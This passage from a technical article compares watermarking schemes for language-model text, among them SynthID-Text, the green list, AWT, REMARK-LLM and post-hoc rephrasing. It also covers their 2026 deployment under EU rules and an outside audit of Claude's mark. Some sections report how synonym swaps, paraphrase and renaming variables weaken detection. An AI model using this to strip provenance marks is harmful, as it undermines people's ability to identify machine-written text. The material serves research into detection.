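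Suppose there is one layer with two candidates, and only "overcast" has a score of 1. "Grey" wins only if both candidates are "grey", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so "overcast" wins with a probability of 0.64. This is lower than the green list's 0.83, but further layers increase it.

To detect the mark, the software recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them over all $T$ tokens and $m$ layers:

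$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the score in layer $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the number the hash produced at position $t$. The average score is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. As with the green list, longer texts give stronger evidence and predictable texts give little. If all eight candidates are "Obama", for example, the tournament picks "Obama" whatever the scores are.

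Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers. Actually running the tournament would take more than a billion candidates per token, but software can calculate each layer's effect on the probabilities directly. If a second layer also favours only "overcast", the word's probability rises from 0.64 to 0.87. Later layers have less effect, because after many layers one word usually has most of the probability.

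### What a watermark does to the model's choices

The two schemes give different results when averaged over their random preferences. Suppose an independent fair coin toss decides whether each word is favoured. The table gives the probability of "overcast" in each of the four equally likely cases. Without a watermark, the probability is 0.40.

| Favoured words | Green list, $\delta = 2$ | Tournament, one layer, two candidates |
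|---|---|---|
| Only "overcast" | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Only "grey" | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Under the green list, the probability of "overcast" rises by 0.43 when it alone is green and falls by only 0.32 when "grey" alone is green. Over many keys and contexts, the model would therefore write "overcast" slightly more often than it would without the watermark. This lasting change, called distortion, favours less likely words, so a strong green-list watermark can make the writing worse.

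The tournament's gains and losses cancel exactly for any starting probability $p$. A word wins with probability $1-(1-p)^2$ if it is the only one with a score of 1, and with probability $p^2$ if it is the only one with a score of 0. These probabilities add up to $2p$, so their average is $p$. The cancellation depends on having two candidates in each match. With three candidates, "overcast" would average about 0.41. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a distortionary setting for providers who want a stronger mark and can accept some loss of quality.

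Although the probability of "overcast" averages 0.40, it might be 0.64 every time for one key and one set of preceding tokens. People who ask the same question may therefore get more similar answers than they would without the watermark, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of variety between responses. To limit repetition within a response, they switch the watermark off whenever the last four tokens have already occurred together in that text.

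### Detection tests and the Gemini trial

Dathathri and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with the green list on 200-token answers that Google's open model Gemma 7B wrote to requests for simple explanations. Both schemes generated random numbers the same way, so they differed only in how they chose tokens. When the two schemes reduced text quality equally, as measured by perplexity, SynthID-Text detected substantially more of the watermarked answers.

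The tournament outperformed the green list in SynthID-Text's distortionary setting, but Gemini uses the setting that preserves the average probabilities, so that result does not describe the version Google deployed. In the same October 2024 paper, Dathathri and colleagues compared Gemini's setting with Gumbel sampling, which uses the random-number trick that AWT borrowed for training but generates the numbers from a key. SynthID-Text again detected more watermarked text, especially when the model had few likely words to choose from.

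To see whether users would notice the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the marked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

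The Gemini trial provides much stronger evidence on quality than AWT's six judges could, although ratings from users who see only one answer would not reveal a loss of variety. The trial did not measure how often the detector worked. SynthID-Text with thirty layers slowed Gemma 7B by only 0.57%, compared with 0.28% for the green list.

### Deployment in December 2026

Google was already marking Gemini's responses when the paper appeared in 2024. Most other large providers acted after the European Union required marking by law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to a timeline on the marketing site Switas.

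The European Commission (2026) also backs a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. By November it had extended marking from its new models to many older ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Its detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to companies that need it for their own compliance. Anthropic says the mark contains nothing about the user, so it can't do the tracing that AWT was intended to allow.

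Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that a human-written press release could pick up an AI watermark if the press office used Claude to tidy or translate it. Anthropic says light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. A translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A positive result therefore means that Claude probably processed the text at some point, but doesn't show who wrote it.

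OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that the company is marking ChatGPT text in the EU and letting API customers choose whether to mark theirs. Like SynthID-Text, textGrain uses a key to shift the choice of tokens in a way that averages out across keys. It also limits how much of the model's freedom to vary its answers the key can use up, as 樊 (2026) explains in the *China Science Daily* article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*.

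OpenAI's own tests show that its watermark is harder to detect in shorter passages and after editing. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token ones. In a test of edited 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

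On 2 December, Mistral published a watermarking method based on Gumbel sampling. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that the method detected 91–95% of 256-token outputs at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. In Mistral's tests, it did better than SynthID-Text and textGrain when each method reduced variety by the same amount.

### Testing Claude from the outside

Because providers restrict their detectors, the public mostly has to take their word that a model is marked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to check Anthropic's statement without the key by choosing prompts, collecting thousands of answers from a model, and testing whether they followed a pattern that a watermark would cause. AWT's secrecy test was a different task, in which a classifier sorted individual texts into marked and unmarked and scored 0.53.

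The audit began with a test that Gloaguen and colleagues published in 2025. The model must copy a short phrase ending in a run of digits, then add a word chosen at random from a list of four. If a watermark hashes the preceding tokens, the word it favours should depend on the digits, however the phrase begins. The test detected SynthID-Text on a small open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked. On Claude Fable 5.1, whose output Anthropic says it watermarks, the test detected no watermark in any of ten configurations.

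Those results do not show that the mark was missing. SynthID-Text adds no mark when a run of tokens has occurred before, and a provider could count the prompt as part of that history. Digits copied from the prompt would then be unmarked, and those are the digits the test measures. Desyatirikov made this one change on the open model, and the test no longer detected the watermark, although it was still active elsewhere in the output. Whether Anthropic's version works this way is not public.

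Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the digits would first appear together in the model's answer. The prompt gave a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked the model to write it without the spaces. Nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit. On Fable, the share of answers with the most common word varied by 0.57 between the versions. On two other Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked, it varied by 0.07 and 0.12.

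The main statistical test was positive, but Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some versions of the number more often than others. Uneven refusals could themselves produce a pattern, and the plan Desyatirikov wrote before collecting the data ruled out a positive verdict in that case. The formal result was therefore inconclusive. An unmarked open model also varied by 0.59 on the same task, so a large variation does not prove that a watermark is present.

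A repeat in November provided better evidence. By then Anthropic had listed the two comparison models as watermarked. One of them, Sonnet 5, now varied by 0.47 instead of 0.12 on the same prompts, refused nothing, and favoured the same words after the same digits as Fable. A natural bias towards certain digits is unlikely to have appeared in an existing model within two months, and Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation. But the other model, Haiku 4.5, still showed no clear effect. Desyatirikov has asked Anthropic for access to the detector to check for the watermark directly.

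## AWT tested beside later watermarks

In *REMARK-LLM*, Zhang, Hussain and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) compared AWT with the green list on segments of 80 tokens. They also tested their own learned watermark, also called REMARK-LLM, so they had a rival method to promote.

REMARK-LLM keeps AWT's hiding and revealing networks and trains them together with the same Gumbel-Softmax method, but it has no discriminator. It starts from T5, a larger language model already trained on a great deal of text, whereas AWT learned English from Wikipedia articles alone. It also masks half the input tokens given to the hiding network, which pushes the network to rephrase instead of copying. During training, the revealing network is given copies with tokens deleted, added or replaced, much like the distortion step that AWT left out.

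REMARK-LLM also differs from AWT in how it chooses among several candidate outputs. It keeps the one from which its own reading network recovers the most bits, whereas AWT's best-of-many sampling keeps the most natural one.

### Longer messages and unfamiliar text

Zhang and colleagues trained AWT and REMARK-LLM on ChatGPT's answers to online questions, then tested them on other answers and on research abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten. They also trained separate versions of both on WikiText-2 and tested them on that corpus and on abstracts by human researchers. The table shows the share of message bits that each method recovered from 80 tokens.

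| Test text | AWT, 4 bits | REMARK-LLM, 4 bits | AWT, 8 bits | REMARK-LLM, 8 bits | AWT, 16 bits | REMARK-LLM, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers (familiar) | 96% | 97% | 74% | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| WikiText-2 (familiar) | 97% | 97% | 78% | 90% | 50% | 76% |
| ChatGPT abstracts (unfamiliar) | 84% | 97% | 62% | 94% | 50% | 74% |
| Human abstracts (unfamiliar) | 71% | 97% | 64% | 89% | 50% | 76% |

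AWT did about as well as its successor, REMARK-LLM, on familiar text with four-bit messages. On the abstracts, AWT's accuracy fell to 84% and 71%, while REMARK-LLM's barely changed. This is probably the trial's most damaging result for AWT, because a provider whose customers request every kind of writing would constantly have to watermark unfamiliar text.

Eight bits were too many for AWT even on familiar text, and with sixteen it did no better than chance. A message that is too long also makes it harder to detect that a text is watermarked. In ChatGPT answers of 640 tokens, AWT recovered 94.5% of a 32-bit message but only 68.4% of a 64-bit one. The first result is about 30 matching bits out of 32, which would happen by chance in one of 8 million unmarked texts. The second is about 44 out of 64, which would happen in about one of 500.

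AWT stayed much closer to the original wording than REMARK-LLM. On BLEU-4, which measures how many four-word runs two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1, AWT scored 0.91 to 0.96 with four bits, and REMARK-LLM scored 0.26 to 0.43. Some of REMARK-LLM's changes were errors. In one published sample, it renamed Salvador Dalí "William Dali" and changed the date of *The Persistence of Memory* from 1931 to 1913. Skilful paraphrase can also lower the score.

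### Detection after editing

For the attacks, Zhang and colleagues reported the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen watermarked text above a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Attack | AWT | REMARK-LLM | Green list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 6% of words | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Random addition of 6% of words | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
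| Rephrasing with T5 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Marking again with another REMARK-LLM | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

REMARK-LLM had an advantage in the first two rows, because its training included random deletions and additions and AWT's did not.

AWT's scores look far worse than in its own paper, where random edits cut bit accuracy by at most 6.5%. Much of the gap may have existed before the edits. The attacks used ChatGPT abstracts, which this copy of AWT had not been trained on, and Zhang and colleagues do not state how long the message was. If it was eight bits in a single segment, AWT's 62% accuracy on unedited abstracts would give an AUC of about 0.69, assuming independent errors, and the deletions would have barely lowered it. With a four-bit message, the AUC before editing would be about 0.85, and the edits would have lowered it considerably.

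AWT's score also depends on the measure used. An unmarked segment matches all four bits by chance one time in 16, so even at 97% bit accuracy, detection from a single segment has an AUC of only about 0.95.

*Robust Multi-bit Natural Language Watermarking through Invariant Features* separately reran AWT's official code at twice the original payload per word, and its results support the point about message length. AWT misread 26% of the bits in unedited WikiText-2, close to the 22% error rate in the eight-bit test above. Deleting 5% of the words raised the error rate only to 28%. But on *Dracula* and *Wuthering Heights*, the same deletions raised it from 10–11% to about 28%, so AWT's resistance to random edits does not hold for all texts.

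Training on film reviews failed and produced incomprehensible sentences. Five readers rated AWT's versions of sentences from the two novels 1.32 points less fluent than the originals. Abdelnabi and Fritz had found a gap of 0.15 points, but they used half the payload and chose the best of 20 samples.

### The green list's scores

The REMARK-LLM paper lists an "extraction rate" for the green list in the same column as AWT's bit accuracy, but the green list's figure is a detection rate. Zhang and colleagues counted a green-list text as a success if its $z$ exceeded 4, which gave a rate of 99.43% on ChatGPT answers. The rate is identical at 4, 8 and 16 bits because the green-list watermark carries no message.

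The paper also concludes that the green list badly damages the text, but its test does not support this. AWT and REMARK-LLM each rewrote an existing passage. For the green list, the small model OPT-2.7B read the first 40 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 80. Zhang and colleagues compared this continuation with the original and found a similarity of 0.62, against 0.94 for AWT. The continuation would have differed from the original even without a watermark. To isolate the damage, they needed to compare marked and unmarked continuations of the same prompt.

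### How much text each method needs

A fairer comparison fixes the false-positive rate and measures how much text each detector needs. None of these papers makes this comparison, but their figures allow a rough calculation. A $z$ of 4 corresponds to about 3 false positives in 100,000. AWT needs at least four segments to reach that level, because three segments carry only 12 bits, and all 12 match by chance in one of every 4,096 texts. The table assumes 97% bit accuracy and independent errors.

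| Length in words | Message bits | Matches required | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 16 | 16 | 61% |
| 400 | 20 | 19 | 88% |
| 480 | 24 | 22 | 97% |

In its own test, the green list caught 98.4% of marked passages at the same threshold using 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. AWT therefore needs about three times as much text. At the 86% accuracy of its best-of-20 output, AWT would need about 1,200 words.

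This estimate is probably optimistic for AWT, since errors are likely to cluster in passages that are hard to mark. It is also optimistic for the green list, which was tested with a small model on open-ended news writing. AWT's 480 words would carry a 24-bit message, while the green list's 150 words would carry no message.

### Rewriting a text with a sampling-time watermark

A sampling-time watermark does not have to come from the model that first wrote the text. A second language model can rephrase an existing document and add the watermark as it writes. Researchers at Meta tested this in December 2025, in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*

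Their software splits a document into chunks and asks a model to rephrase each one without changing its meaning, style or structure. It steers the model's choice of tokens with a scheme such as the green list, SynthID-Text or Gumbel sampling, so that scheme's usual detector works on the result. The team tried models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters.

Gumbel sampling gave the best balance of quality and detection when the models drew tokens in the ordinary way. Its main drawback in a chatbot is that the same prompt always gets the same answer, but this matters little when a document needs rewriting only once. The other schemes improved much more with beam search, which keeps several partial versions of the text and extends the most promising. Larger models preserved meaning better but left weaker watermarks, because they concentrated probability on fewer next tokens.

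In one example, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rephrased about 160 words of *A Christmas Carol*, and the detector returned a p-value of 0.000017. AWT could put only eight bits in a passage of that length, so its p-value could not fall below 0.004.

The rephrasing was less faithful than its similarity score of 0.90 suggests. It changed Dickens's joke that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about the ghost to "more of gristle than of flesh". In another passage, which scored 0.93, it gave Scrooge's "very low fire" flames of "fierce intensity". AWT makes clumsier mistakes, such as swapping prepositions, but these rarely reverse a description.

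The model needs to rephrase long documents in chunks. When it rephrased 4,000 tokens at once, it began to summarise and returned only 70% of the original length. Working in chunks, it kept 86% of the length, and the watermark was far stronger.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* dismisses AWT and similar networks as ineffective, citing low capacity and unreliable detection, but did not include AWT in its trials. The two methods' results are closer than that judgment implies. On English Wikipedia articles, rephrasing with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a median p-value of about 1 in 6,500 for 400 to 600 tokens at the model's standard randomness setting. A text of that length would hold four AWT segments, carrying 16 bits in total. At 97% accuracy, most such texts would match all 16 bits, for a p-value of 1 in 65,536. Raising the Llama model's randomness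 slightly lowered its median p-value to about 7 in a billion, with little loss of similarity to the original text. AWT has no comparable setting, and its 97% accuracy holds only for text like its training data.

### Checking for false positives

The Meta team also examined a problem that AWT's tests had left open, which is that a provider's single key may happen to favour common phrases. If ordinary English then comes out 50.5% green instead of 50%, the bias would hardly affect short texts, but it would add about 3 to the $z$ of an unmarked text of 100,000 tokens.

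The team therefore tried 50 keys for each setup on unmarked texts and chose the one whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1. They then confirmed that the real false-positive rates matched the theoretical ones on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, which averaged 715 tokens. A provider could screen AWT's messages in the same way.

### Code leaves little room

Code was much harder to mark than prose, because a rewritten program still has to work. The team rephrased 1,138 short Python programs and ran each program's tests. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at standard randomness, 92% of the programs still worked, but the detector found almost none of the working ones at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. With the 8-billion-parameter model at much higher randomness, 71% still worked, and the detector found 29% of those.

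The marks that survived often came from renamed variables, such as "n" for "number". Renaming those variables again could weaken the watermark without changing the program's logic.

### Learned watermarks after AWT

*Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024) also follows AWT in training the model that writes the watermark together with the one that reads it, but uses language models in place of AWT's small networks. According to *SAEMark* (2025), it divides a text into segments of about a sentence and paraphrases each one to carry a single bit. A text classifier reads the bits, and training alternates between the paraphraser and the classifier. At around 20 words per sentence, the payload is about the same as AWT's four bits in 80 words.

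*An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking* (2025) moves the learned encoder into the generation process, where it adjusts the language model's logits. A decoder network is trained with it to detect the watermark. Training also includes a text editor to help the watermark survive edits, but editing blocks gradients, just as AWT's choice of words did. The method therefore prompts the language model itself to act as the editor, in a form that gradients can pass through. According to the paper, the trained networks work with different language models, which removes one reason for preferring a post-hoc watermark.

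Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, put learnable watermarks in a separate category from training-free ones. AWT's two main features are that it is learned and that it carries a payload, but most schemes that now carry a payload are training-free.

### Carrying a message during generation

*SAMark* (2026) describes two basic ways for a sampling-time watermark to carry a message: splitting the vocabulary into several groups, or splitting the text into chunks that each hold part of the message. Both weaken the signal if the pieces are too small. MPAC, a 2024 scheme, combines them. *XMARK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that MPAC cuts the message into blocks of, say, two bits, and the previous token determines which block the next token helps to carry. A keyed hash divides the vocabulary into four groups, one for each possible value of the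 block (00, 01, 10 and 11), and the software favours tokens from the group that matches the block's value. To read the message, the decoder counts how often each group occurs for each block and picks the most frequent.

MPAC favours only one group of tokens at a time, a quarter of the vocabulary, which distorts the writing. XMark instead favours every group except the one that matches the message, so the decoder looks for the rarest group. It divides the vocabulary in two ways, each with its own key, and favours the tokens that qualify under both, about 56% of the vocabulary. Each token provides evidence under both divisions.

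When a Llama model continued news text, XMark recovered 98.75% of an 8-bit message from 150 tokens, and MPAC recovered 94%. AWT would fit five or six bits into 150 tokens and recover 97% of them. But the accuracy of the sampling-time schemes depends on how much freedom the task leaves the model in choosing words. On news summaries of the same total length, XMark's accuracy dropped to about 75%. *MC$^2$Mark* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness with a multi-bit scheme that leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged, as SynthID-Text does in Gemini.

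Longer texts can carry longer messages. With 1,000 tokens of continued news text, XMark recovered 93% of a 64-bit message, or about 60 bits. The chance of an unmarked text matching a given 64-bit message that closely is less than one in ten trillion, so a provider could check a text against a list of millions of customers with very little risk of naming the wrong one.
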